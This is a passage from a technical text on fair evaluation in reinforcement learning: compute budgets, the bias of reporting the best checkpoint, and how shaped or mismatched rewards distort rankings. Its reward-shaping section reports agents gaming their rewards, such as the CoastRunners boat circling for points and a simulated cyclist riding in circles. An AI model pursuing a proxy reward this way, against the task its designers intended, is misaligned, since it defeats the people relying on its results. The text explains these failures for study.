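At equal steps, MeanQ-BBF scored the highest of the three, 0.12 above BBF, but it used eight times as much computation as BBF. Scaled BBF used the most computation and scored the lowest, so more computation does not guarantee a better score. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how much computation a method needs. MeanQ-BBF has five times as many parameters as BBF but needs more than eight times the GPU-hours, partly because each of its five networks learns from the predictions of all five.

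The experiment does not show that an ensemble is the best use of eight times the computation. To save resources, the researchers ran every method with two updates per step, although earlier work found that BBF performs best with eight. By the formula above, BBF with eight updates would use about four times as much computation as the version they tested, and half as much as the ensemble. Comparing it with the ensemble would be a useful next experiment.

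### GPU-hours and elapsed time

Ranking methods by training time instead of steps can reverse their order. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated control tasks with six seeds. SAC and TD-MPC2, which store and reuse their data, generally needed fewer steps to perform well than PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates. But PPO often took less time because it ran 2,048 copies of the simulator at once. On a task called finger-spin, PPO was clearly faster in hours even though it clearly needed more steps in the same training runs.

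SAC and TD-MPC2 each ran one copy of the simulator, the default for both, so the result is better evidence about common setups than about the algorithms themselves. The plots against time also highlight each method's best run, while the plots against steps show the mean.

Elapsed time also depends on hardware and software, which makes it hard to compare across papers. *FlashSAC* (2026) measures the simulator's time and the algorithm's time separately and adds them, so a reader with a slower simulator can substitute their own simulator time. GPU-hours and elapsed time can also differ. Fu and colleagues note that extra updates have to run one after another, while a larger network mostly adds work that a GPU can do in parallel, so the same additional computation can cause different delays.

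Papers on language-model training often plot accuracy against training steps (rounds of updates), but the amount of text the model generates per step can differ greatly. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem and learns from the differences in their rewards, so it learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. DAPO discards such groups and generates more until the batch is full. In *RLVR without Ineffective Samples*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose POPO, which replaces them with recent groups from memory. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic.

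| Method | Accuracy | Answers generated | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.6% | 205,000 | 2.8 |
| DAPO | 61.5% | 877,000 | 5.6 |
| POPO | 60.4% | 205,000 | 3.2 |

At equal training steps, DAPO scores about 10 points higher than GRPO, but it generated more than four times as many answers. POPO comes within about a point of DAPO without the extra answers, so DAPO has little advantage over POPO when the budget includes generation. *DAPO* (2025) argues that the extra sampling need not slow training, because the longest answers usually determine how long generation takes. The table partly supports this, since four times the answers took only twice the time.

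The training budget should include generation, which can take most of the training time. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) profiled one GRPO run in which generation took 72.9% of the elapsed time and updates took 12.7%. Tokens are a better unit than answers because answers vary in length. POPO took longer than GRPO for the same number of answers, which Mao and colleagues attribute to longer answers.

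### Costs outside the budget

Even a carefully chosen unit usually covers only the final training run. Several costs come earlier:

- **Pretraining.** An agent may start with a network that has already learned from other data. Kielak left one competitor's pretrained version out of the comparison because it had learned from expert play.
- **Demonstrations.** Recordings of skilled play give an agent experience that it did not have to collect itself.
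- **Data for a learned reward.** If people rate or compare examples of behaviour to train a reward model, both their time and the examples cost something.
- **Tuning runs.** Patterson and colleagues note that testing H hyperparameter settings with N runs each takes N × H runs. With 20 settings, 5 runs each and 100,000 steps per run, tuning uses 10 million steps, a hundred times the stated budget.

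Tuning runs are easy to overlook in papers about learning from little data. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives each agent a budget of 1 billion frames, which does not include the runs used to tune the hyperparameters on eight games.

Whether the budget should include pretraining, demonstrations or tuning depends on the comparison. If two methods start from the same pretrained language model, counting its pretraining does not change which method uses less. If only one method needs demonstrations, leaving them out favours that method. Work done once for many later tasks, such as a single round of tuning, adds less per task than work repeated for every new task.

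### Reporting experience and computation

Methods can often make up for less experience with more computation. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) shows that the number of updates per environment step predictably controls the trade-off between the data and computation an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. A paper should therefore report both data and computation, ideally with one learning curve against environment steps and another against GPU-hours.

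Fu and colleagues combine the two costs in one budget:

F = C + δ · D

Here δ is the number of GPU-hours treated as equivalent to a million steps of experience. Suppose method A reaches a target return with 1 million steps and 10 GPU-hours, while method B needs 400,000 steps and 40 GPU-hours. A's total is then 10 + δ GPU-hours and B's is 40 + 0.4δ. The totals are equal at δ = 50.

In a fast simulator that produces a million steps in one GPU-hour, A costs 11 GPU-hours and B about 40. On a robot that takes ten actions per second, a million steps take about 28 hours. If an hour of robot time costs as much as 10 GPU-hours, then δ, the cost of a million steps, is about 278 GPU-hours, so A costs the equivalent of 288 GPU-hours and B about 151. Readers can repeat this calculation with their own prices only if the paper reports both steps and GPU-hours.

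## Which checkpoint is reported

A single training run usually produces many scores. If researchers train a model for 680 steps and test it every 20 steps, they get 34 scores, but the main table of their paper reports only one. Two papers with the same task, reward and budget can therefore report scores that aren't comparable, because the researchers used different rules to choose the checkpoint.

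### Five rules

| Rule | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | How good the agent is when the budget runs out |
| Average over the last few checkpoints | The level the method holds near the end of the budget |
| Best on separate validation tasks | How good an agent a user gets by training and then picking a checkpoint with other data |
| Best on the test itself | The highest test score that anyone saw during training |
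| Best across runs | The highest score among several trained agents |

The simplest choice is to report the last checkpoint. It is chosen without looking at its score, so chance is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. But the score depends on a single moment of training. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints reduces the noise. If each score has a standard error of 3 points and the errors are independent, the average of five has a standard error of 1.3 points. However, the average doesn't measure the performance of any single agent that someone could use.

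Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, used a version of this rule for agents that had to discover a hidden cause in two small simulated tasks. They tested each agent every 1,000 steps, producing 501 scores per run, and smoothed the scores with a moving average that gives older scores progressively less weight. They reported the last point of the smoothed curve, averaged over 50 seeds, and also plotted the whole curve. If the noise in successive tests were independent, this smoothing would reduce it to between a fifth and a quarter of its original size, but the reduction may be smaller because every test used the same 50 starting conditions. The smoothed score also lags behind an agent's current performance if the agent is still improving.

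In *DyJR* (2026), a study of a way to reuse old answers when training language models, the researchers chose the best checkpoint using the test itself. They tested every 80 steps on six mathematics benchmarks, with no separate validation set, and reported the checkpoint with the highest average. In the main comparison, step 240 had the highest average for every method and every run. The ranking is therefore the same as at a fixed budget of 240 steps, but the researchers could not have known that when they adopted the rule.

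Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that a user who trains several agents and keeps the best one is running a different algorithm from the original. This answers a defence sometimes given for reporting the best run, which is that a user could select an agent the same way. If A is the original method, the user runs A^N, which trains N agents with A and returns the best. A researcher who trains five agents and reports the highest score has run A^5 only once, so estimating its performance takes several groups of five. A^5 also uses five times the budget of A, so a fair comparison would give the baseline five attempts as well.

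### The bias of the maximum

The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, because a checkpoint can come out on top by being good or by being lucky. The size of the effect is easiest to see when all the checkpoints are equally good. Suppose that k checkpoints have the same true score μ, and that each measured score is

Sᵢ = μ + σ·Zᵢ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the Zᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The largest Zᵢ is below some value x only if all k of them are, which has probability Φ(x)^k, where Φ(x) is the probability that one draw is below x. The expected maximum follows from this distribution:

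E[max Sᵢ] = μ + m_k·σ, with m_k = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

where φ is the normal density. The integral has to be worked out numerically for most k.

| Checkpoints, k | m_k | Bias when σ = 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 |

Noise of 3 points is ordinary, since a model that answers half the questions correctly has a standard error of that size on a test of about 280 questions. With 20 equally good checkpoints, the best score would then be 5.6 points too high on average. In the example of method A scoring 410 and the baseline 350, two equally good methods would show a gap of 60 on average if the 410 were the best of 20 checkpoints, the 350 came from a last checkpoint, and each score had noise of 32 points.

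Real scores are rarely independent. When every checkpoint answers the same questions, an easy set of questions raises all the scores together. The shared part of the noise cannot affect which checkpoint wins, so only the rest contributes to the bias. If any two scores have correlation ρ, then

bias = m_k · σ · √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.75, the bias for 20 checkpoints falls from 5.6 to 2.8 points. The shared error still makes the reported score too high or too low, but it shifts the last checkpoint's score by the same amount, and it partly cancels when comparing two methods tested on the same questions. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other more than distant ones do, so testing 100 closely spaced checkpoints gives fewer independent chances of a lucky score than the table assumes.

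Checkpoints also differ in true quality. If the agent improves a great deal over the first ten of 20 checkpoints and then levels off, only the last ten have a realistic chance of winning, and the bias is about 1.54σ instead of 1.87σ. Checkpoints may also go up and down around a steady level. If their true scores vary with standard deviation τ, and both kinds of variation are normal and independent, the winner's expected lead over the average checkpoint is

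lead = m_k · √(τ² + σ²)

and the share of that lead that is real is τ²/(τ² + σ²). With 20 checkpoints and σ = 3, a τ of 3 gives a lead of 7.9 points, half of which would survive a new test. A τ of 1 gives a lead of 5.9 points, of which only 0.6 would survive. The two leads look much alike in a paper.

Reporting the maximum score helps some methods more than others. Suppose two equally good methods both have independent noise of 3 points, but one is tested 100 times during training and the other ten times. The first will appear 2.9 points better on average. The maximum also favours noisier methods. With 20 tests each, it raises the score of a method with noise of 6 points by 11.2 points, and that of a method with noise of 2 points by only 3.7, although a user would normally prefer the steadier method.

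Scores vary between checkpoints partly because the agent changes and partly because of chance in the test. Telling the two apart requires testing the same checkpoint more than once. The part of a score due to chance does not carry over when someone later uses the checkpoint.

### DER, CURL and SUNRISE

On Atari 100k, CURL appeared to beat DER because the two methods' scores were reported by different rules. CURL teaches the agent to recognise different crops of the same screen image, and DER is the version of Rainbow tuned for short training. Agarwal and colleagues found that the CURL paper had reported the highest of ten evaluations during training. When they scored DER the same way, it scored far above the published CURL result.

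They also compared the two methods under a common rule, training each method 100 times on each of the 26 games and scoring every agent by its average return over 100 test episodes after training. These results strongly favour DER. On this benchmark, switching between the two rules changed the scores by more than the actual difference between the methods.

For SUNRISE, which trains an ensemble of agents, researchers tried eight hyperparameter settings on each game, with three runs per setting, and reported the best setting for each game separately. To imitate this, Agarwal and colleagues gave DER a dummy hyperparameter that had no effect on the algorithm. Its eight settings were therefore eight groups of three runs of the same algorithm, and any gain from choosing the best group was due to luck. This gain accounted for a large part of SUNRISE's improvement over DER.

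If single runs on a game have a standard deviation of σ, the average of three has a standard deviation of 0.58σ. The formula for the maximum then gives an expected overestimate of roughly 0.82σ for the best of eight such averages. The choice is made separately for each game, so the expected error is upward on all 26 games, and averaging over them does not remove it.

Agarwal and colleagues used their own implementation of DER and changed one of its settings, which weakens the link to the published DER result. This does not affect their comparison of the two scoring rules, because they applied both to the same version of DER. They also note that reporting the best score during training goes back to the 2015 DQN paper.

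### The same runs under three rules

Researchers who save their test scores can check how much the rule for choosing which checkpoint to report matters without any new training. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) includes such a check for language models trained with RLVR. The paper studies a technique in which the model writes a solution, then writes several new continuations from some point within it. Comparing their outcomes helps show which steps mattered.

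The experiments compared four ways of choosing that point. The two baselines cut the solution in the middle or where the model's wording was most uncertain. The two new methods cut where the model's expected final answer changed most, and they differ in how they detect the change: PROBE-JS asks the model for its answer, and LENS-SHIFT reads it from the model's internal activations. With three models and two subjects, mathematics and programming, this made 24 training set-ups, or "arms". The researchers tested each arm every 20 steps and scored it in three ways:

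- **Single best checkpoint:** the one with the highest average over the benchmarks, which is the rule behind the paper's main results.
- **Best checkpoint for each benchmark:** up to three different checkpoints behind a single row of the table.
- **Fixed budget:** the checkpoint at the same step for every arm in a group.

Choosing a checkpoint for each benchmark added 0.52 points on average to the single-best scores. Compared with the fixed-budget scores, it added 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new methods. By subtraction, the single-best rule added about 1.3 points to the fixed-budget scores. Some of that gain may be real, since a model can get worse after its peak, and some is luck. The researchers chose and scored the checkpoints on the same benchmarks, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the gain is luck.

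The main result in mathematics survived: one of the new methods had the highest average on all three models under every rule. Since choosing the peak helped the baselines slightly more, the rule did not create the new methods' lead. Several smaller differences did depend on it:

- In mathematics on the OLMo model, PROBE-JS led LENS-SHIFT by 23.3% to 22.2% at their best checkpoints, but both scored 21.2% at the fixed budget.
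- In programming on the Qwen model, PROBE-JS led under the single-best rule, with 32.2% against 31.8% for the better baseline. At the fixed budget, the uncertainty baseline led, and all four arms were within 0.8 points.
- Second place in mathematics on Qwen changed hands, as did second and third place in programming on the Nemotron model.

The arms were also tested a different number of times. In mathematics on OLMo, the baseline that cuts in the middle ran for 460 steps and was tested 23 times, while PROBE-JS ran for 340 steps and was tested 17 times. This difference matters little here, because it amounts to only about 0.14σ in the formula. A bigger problem is that the single-best rule scores the arms at different points in training, step 440 for that baseline and step 260 for PROBE-JS. The result therefore compares the best score each arm reached within its budget, not their scores after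 equal training.

A gap of a few tenths of a point between best checkpoints is therefore weak evidence for ranking one method above another. PROBE-JS's 2.6-point lead over the better baseline on OLMo mathematics is more convincing, because the new methods stayed ahead when the rule for choosing the reported checkpoint changed.

### Choosing and scoring on the same questions

Splitting the test questions in two lets us measure the luck directly. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) did this with 75 training runs in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to imitate example answers, without any reward, but the problem of choosing a checkpoint is the same. Each run had 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints, and the median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points, which seems to leave plenty to gain from a good choice.

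For each run, the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half of the questions was compared with the last checkpoint on both halves, and this was repeated for 200 random splits. On the half used for choosing, the selected checkpoint was 1.33 points better than the last one. On the other half, it was only 0.05 points better, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.34.

A gap of 3.5 points could arise with little or no real difference between checkpoints. Among ten equally good checkpoints with independent noise, the expected gap between best and worst is about 3.1 standard deviations, so noise with a standard deviation of 1.1 points would be enough.

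Choosing the checkpoint on separate validation questions gave a similar result. Across 81 runs, the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy scored 0.01 points below the last one on the test, with a confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.24. In a group of 60 runs, increasing the number of validation questions from 32 to just over 300 raised the chosen checkpoint's test accuracy by 0.32 points, which made it about as accurate as the last checkpoint but not clearly better.

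These results may not carry over fully to reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning seldom collapses as some reinforcement-learning runs do, and when a run collapses, an earlier checkpoint really is better. Splitting the questions into halves also makes a poor choice of checkpoint more likely, because the choice is based on fewer questions. Still, the experiment shows that a visible peak in a curve is not enough evidence that the peak is real.

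*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a text collection. Verma at first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions from each dataset. The chosen checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions. On 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. Some checkpoints with similar scores also changed rank.

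This fall may also have happened because the 36 questions were easy, in which case every checkpoint, including the last, would have scored too high on them. With a true accuracy of 55.6%, the standard error on 36 questions is 8.3 points, so a score 11 points too high would not be very unusual even without selection, though selection makes such an error more likely. The case is best read as a warning about small tests, and it is unknown how much of the fall came from choosing the highest score.

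Verma lists the 95% margin of error for tests of different sizes, for an accuracy near 50%. The last column gives the margin for the difference between two scores with independent errors, which is √2 times as large.

| Questions | Margin for one score | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 points | ±23.1 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±13.9 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±6.2 points |
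| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.4 points |

Verma recommends using at least 500 questions to choose a checkpoint and says this is enough to detect a 5-point difference. Judging by the last column, 500 seems slightly too few if the errors are independent. Giving both checkpoints the same questions and comparing their answers question by question usually makes the margin smaller.

Even with 500 questions per dataset, two evaluations of Verma's best model gave different overall accuracies, 30.8% and 23.1%. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Verma suspects a difference in the questions, the software that extracts the answers, the search system or the saved checkpoint, and treats the true figure as unresolved. The model was the best of its family in both evaluations, so its ranking is more reliable than either accuracy figure.

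### The case against the last checkpoint

Reporting the last checkpoint avoids the bias of reporting the maximum, but it can be unfair to a good method. If an agent learns well for 140 updates and collapses in the last ten, its final score reflects only the collapse. The linear method in Machado and colleagues' experiments lost most of its Centipede score late in training, and someone who wanted an agent for that game would have kept an earlier checkpoint. Developers of language models also commonly test several checkpoints before they release one, so a score that ignores this selection may be a poor measure of the model people will use.

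This is a good argument for selecting a checkpoint, but it does not justify selecting one by its test score. If researchers choose a checkpoint by its validation score and then measure it on separate test questions, luck in the validation score cannot raise the test score. Noise can still lead them to choose a worse checkpoint, but the test score will reflect that.

*Credit Where It Matters* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) follows this procedure in comparing six methods for training language models to use a computer's command line. The researchers set aside between 54 and 65 tasks for validation, depending on the model and the training data, and trained every method on the same remaining tasks. They then took each method's checkpoint with the highest validation success rate and tested it on Terminal-Bench, which they had not used to choose checkpoints. This rule protects baselines that get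 worse late in training, because it can select a checkpoint from before the decline. Separate training curves for three of the methods still show GRPO improving and then deteriorating, while the new method, DepGPO, keeps a higher reward late in training.

However, the validation sets are small. With one attempt at each of 54 tasks, a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of almost 7 points, so the selected checkpoint may have been a poor choice. In one setting, GRPO's selected checkpoint succeeded in 11.1% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while the starting model succeeded in 15.3%. Either the starting model was not among the candidates or the validation tasks did not predict benchmark performance well. DepGPO scored 25.2% in the same setting, so a better checkpoint for GRPO would probably have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

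In games and simulators, separate data is much easier to collect. A researcher can choose a checkpoint by its scores in one set of episodes, then run the chosen agent on a fresh set and report that score. This keeps lucky results in the first set from inflating the reported score. The new episodes should have different random starting conditions, since repeating the same episodes would repeat much of the same luck.

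The rule for choosing a checkpoint has to be the same for all methods, including how often researchers test, how many episodes or questions they use, and which checkpoints they may choose. Otherwise they have more chances to find a good checkpoint for the method they test more often. Validation tests also use computation, so a comparison with a strict budget should count them.

A score from the best checkpoint doesn't show whether a method maintained its performance. A method that reaches 60% and stays there can get the same score as one that reaches 60% briefly and then falls to 20%. The second method needs someone to monitor training and keep the right checkpoint, which may be impossible if the agent learns while in use. A plot of the whole learning curve shows any later decline and whether the selected checkpoint is part of a plateau or a single high point, which is more likely to be due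 to luck.

A paper can report the last checkpoint beside the selected one without extra training. If both rank the methods the same way, the choice of checkpoint matters little for that comparison. If the rankings differ, the training curves can help a reader decide whether performance really collapsed or a few scores were noisy. Which number is more relevant then depends on how the agent will be used.

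## When the reported reward is a shaped reward

Two papers with the same rule for choosing checkpoints may still report sums of different rewards. Many training rewards include shaping terms, which can help an agent learn the task but can also give a high score to an agent that never completes it.

### Why designers shape rewards

Designers often add shaping because agents earn the task reward too rarely. In *SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents that use software tools, the model learns from groups of attempts, as in GRPO, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. The researchers therefore added 0.1 for each tool call that ran successfully and subtracted 0.1 for each one that failed. Four failed attempts might then earn 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, and the model can learn from the differences.

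Shaping can determine whether an agent learns a task. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) compares many reward functions for a simulated human arm that has to press the correct button. Agents trained without a term for the fingertip's distance from the button, or without a bonus for pressing it, succeeded less than 25% of the time. With several combinations of the two terms, agents succeeded at least 90% of the time.

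The returns from these reward functions have different scales and meanings, so comparing them would not show which function worked best. The researchers instead compared success rates and completion times, and found that agents trained on the squared distance were considerably slower than other successful agents. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) also trained agents on several designed rewards and measured every agent by the original task reward.

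### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that does not change which policies are best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. On each step from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In a maze, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, a step toward the goal then earns 1 and a step away earns −1.

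Suppose that an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The discounted sum of the shaping terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these two terms cancel. The potential of every other state between the first and the last cancels in the same way, which leaves

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

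The shaped return is therefore the task return plus this difference. The term −Φ(s₀) is the same for all agents that start in the same state. The term γ^T Φ(s_T) depends on where and when the episode ends, so an agent's behaviour can change it.

If a task never ends, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If a task has episodes, the designer can remove the term by setting Φ to 0 in every state where an episode ends. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, under these conditions, shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return from a given starting state. The best policies are therefore the same with and without shaping, as the 1999 theorem guarantees.

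The same reasoning covers imperfect policies. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the theorem, notes that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), shaping preserves the order of all policies' returns. A researcher who meets the conditions and sums the rewards with the right discount could therefore rank agents by shaped return and get the same order as by discounted task return.

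Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a poor policy the best one unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### An agent that hovers near the goal

The ranking can change if episodes stop at a cutoff and the designer doesn't set the final potential to zero. Suppose γ = 1, Φ is minus the distance to the goal, agents start at a distance of 10, and reaching the goal earns a task reward of 1.

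One agent moves to a distance of 1 from the goal and stays there until the cutoff. Another reaches the goal in half of its episodes and ends the other half where it started.

| Agent and outcome | Task return | Sum of shaping terms | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers at distance 1 | 0 | −1 + 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Reaches the goal | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 11 |
| Ends where it began | 0 | −10 + 10 = 0 | 0 |
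| Average of the last two | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

The hovering agent has the higher shaped return, 9 against 5.5, although it never completes the task. The other agent would need a success rate above 9/11, or about 82%, to overtake it.

The best policy has not changed in this example, since an agent that always reaches the goal earns 11 and no agent can earn more. But comparisons at a fixed budget usually involve imperfect agents, and the theorem does not guarantee that those agents keep the same ranking here.

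Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the best policy can change too when episodes can end in more than one state. In his example, the first ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The agent chooses between them in a state with a potential of 0, so its shaped reward is 100 + 10γ for the first ending and 1,000γ for the second. For any γ above about 0.1, the second ending has the higher shaped reward.

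Grześ solves this by setting Φ to 0 in the last state of every episode, including episodes ended by a cutoff. The hovering agent's shaped return is then 10. The other agent gets 11 when it succeeds and 10 when it fails, for an average of 10.5. The agents' shaped returns therefore differ by 0.5, as their task returns do.

This solution can defeat the purpose of shaping when a language model learns by comparing whole attempts. *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long computer tasks, uses a potential Φ that measures how much of the work is complete. If Φ were 0 at the end of every attempt, shaping would add the same constant to all attempts at a task, and a group of failures would again have identical rewards. The researchers therefore kept the final potential and trained on

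success + λΦ(s_T)

where success is 1 or 0, Φ runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets the weight of partial progress.

They also calculated how far this can distort a ranking. If two agents have success rates p₁ and p₂, with p₂ the higher, the shaped return can favour the less successful agent only if

p₂ − p₁ < λ(1 − p₁)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 0.25 and p₁ = 0.5, the limit is 0.1. An agent that succeeds in 50% of its attempts and nearly finishes the rest scores almost 0.75, while one that succeeds in 59% but makes no progress in the others scores about 0.74. The distortion was much larger in the maze because the potential there was worth up to ten times the task reward. *Tev* reports only the share of tasks that agents fully complete, so any harm from the shaped reward would show up in its results.

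### Shaping that changes the best policy

A shaping reward of 0.01 for each step toward the goal, with no penalty for steps away, is not potential-based. An agent that moves back and forth for 1,000 steps collects 5.0 in shaping rewards. An agent that walks straight to the goal in 17 steps collects 0.17 plus a task reward of 1, so without discounting it earns a lower return than the one that wanders.

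Klassen quotes a 1998 example in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Klassen uses a simpler task to show how a potential prevents this. Each step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for each forward step, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat them indefinitely. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each forward step, a step back also loses 3. The two steps together earn 2 − 4 = −2, so the agent no longer gains by going back and forth.

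The best-known example is a boat in the video game CoastRunners. Most players think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers assumed the score would reflect success in the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing performance. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its score was on average 20% higher than human players' even though it didn't finish the race.

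DeepMind (2020) interprets the points as shaping rewards that were not potential-based and so changed the best policy. According to OpenAI, the points came from the game's own scoring system and were not added to help the agent learn. Either way, the score is a poor measure of racing. An algorithm that is better at maximising points could appear better at racing while finishing fewer races.

Designers often reward smaller signs of progress, which can cause the same problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which uses language models to write reward functions, warns that bonuses on every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish. A one-time bonus for a milestone cannot accumulate this way, but it may still change which behaviour is best.

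The tool rewards in *SpeechGym* carry a similar risk. If completing the task earned 1, a failed conversation with 15 successful tool calls would earn 1.5 before discounting, more than the 1.3 earned by a successful conversation with three such calls. This hypothetical case shows why the training return should not replace the success rate.

Shaping can also improve one part of a task without improving the whole. In *NormGym* (2026), agents try to reach two goals without violating a social norm. For one type of neural network, a reward for progress toward the goals raised task success, which counts only the goals, from 10.7% to 39.0% on familiar layouts and from 3.0% to 19.0% on new ones. But on new layouts, the agent reached both goals and respected the norm in 2.0% of episodes without the extra reward and 1.3% with it. That small fall may be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement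 as large as the one in task success.

### Scores from different versions of a reward

Two papers may use the same benchmark and still train their agents on different rewards. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened with Meta-World, a collection of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. In the original version, V1, the reward per step on a pick-and-place task reached about 1,200 when the agent succeeded. Developers later overwrote the rewards with a new version, V2, whose maximum is 10. Returns under V1 and V2 are therefore not comparable, even for identical behaviour.

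Papers on Meta-World usually report success rates, which have the same scale under both versions of the reward. But the reward also affects what an agent learns. McLean and colleagues retrained three methods for learning several tasks at once, using each version of the reward and 10 seeds. The table compares their success rates on a set of 10 tasks with those reported in a 2024 paper.

| Method | 2024 paper | Retrained with V1 | Retrained with V2 |
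|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

When MOORE and Soft Modularization both train with V2, Soft Modularization is 1.7 points ahead, a gap too small to establish a winner. The 2024 paper's figures put MOORE 17 points ahead, but MOORE's figure came from V2, while the figure for Soft Modularization closely matches its V1 result. On all 50 tasks, MOORE leads by about 12 points in the paper but trails by 0.5 when both methods train with V2.

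PaCo's published score is still 12 points above its retrained V2 score, so some part of the experiment other than the reward version probably differed too.

Changing the reward also affected some methods much more than others. PaCo gained 47 points from the switch to V2, while Soft Modularization gained less than 14. McLean and colleagues suggest that V2 is easier to learn because its rewards have similar scales across tasks, which helps a network estimate future rewards. Among methods that adapt to new tasks, the change made no clear difference to MAML, but RL² did much worse with V1. One likely reason is that RL² takes the unscaled reward as an input.

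*Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) handled the change more carefully. Its baseline scores differed from those in the original Meta-World paper, and an appendix attributes the difference to the rewritten rewards and links to the relevant code. The researchers ran both the baselines and their new method on the later version of the benchmark. McLean and colleagues recommend this approach and ask researchers to state which version they use.

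Agents can train on different rewards even within one experiment. Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, checked their own comparison of five methods for assigning electric vehicles to charging stations in Rabat and Tangier. The simulations had finished normally and produced plausible results, but the researchers found several errors in the reward code:

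- **A missing penalty.** The reward was supposed to include a penalty for long detours, with a weight of 1. For two neural-network agents, the code scaled the distance twice on the final step of a trip, which reduced the penalty to at most 0.0001. A simpler agent, which stored its estimates in a table, kept the full penalty.
- **A limit in the wrong place.** The code limited rewards to between −2 and 1 even in experiments that were supposed to run without this limit.
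- **Repeated penalties.** The code counted a vehicle that could not get a charging place as a new rejection every second. In one set-up, it recorded an average of 9,402 rejections per episode although only 75 vehicles had set out. That was at least 125 times too many, and each repeat also added a penalty to the agent's training data.

Averaged over four methods, the counting error inflated rejection counts by a factor of 94 to 103 in Rabat and 9 to 12.5 in Tangier, so counts from the two cities were not comparable either.

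Moumni and colleagues did not isolate how much the first two errors changed waiting times or the number of vehicles served. Their evidence shows that giving every method a reward with the same name does not ensure that the rewards match, but it comes from a single program, so it does not show how common such errors are. One easy check is to pass the same recorded step through each agent's reward code and compare the resulting terms.

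### Discounting and clipping

Discounting can change a ranking even without shaping. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 on step 5 and another earns 3 on step 100. With γ = 0.95, their discounted returns are 0.81 and 0.02, so the first policy is better. With γ = 0.99, the returns are 0.96 and 1.11, so the second is better. If two methods train with different discounts, comparing each method's return under its own discount is misleading because the two returns weight later rewards differently.

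Castro recommends that papers state both the training discount and the evaluation discount. Methods may train with different discounts, but the evaluation must use the same one for all of them. Patterson and colleagues add that when a task has no discount of its own, any discount the agent uses is a hyperparameter, and the researcher should report the undiscounted return.

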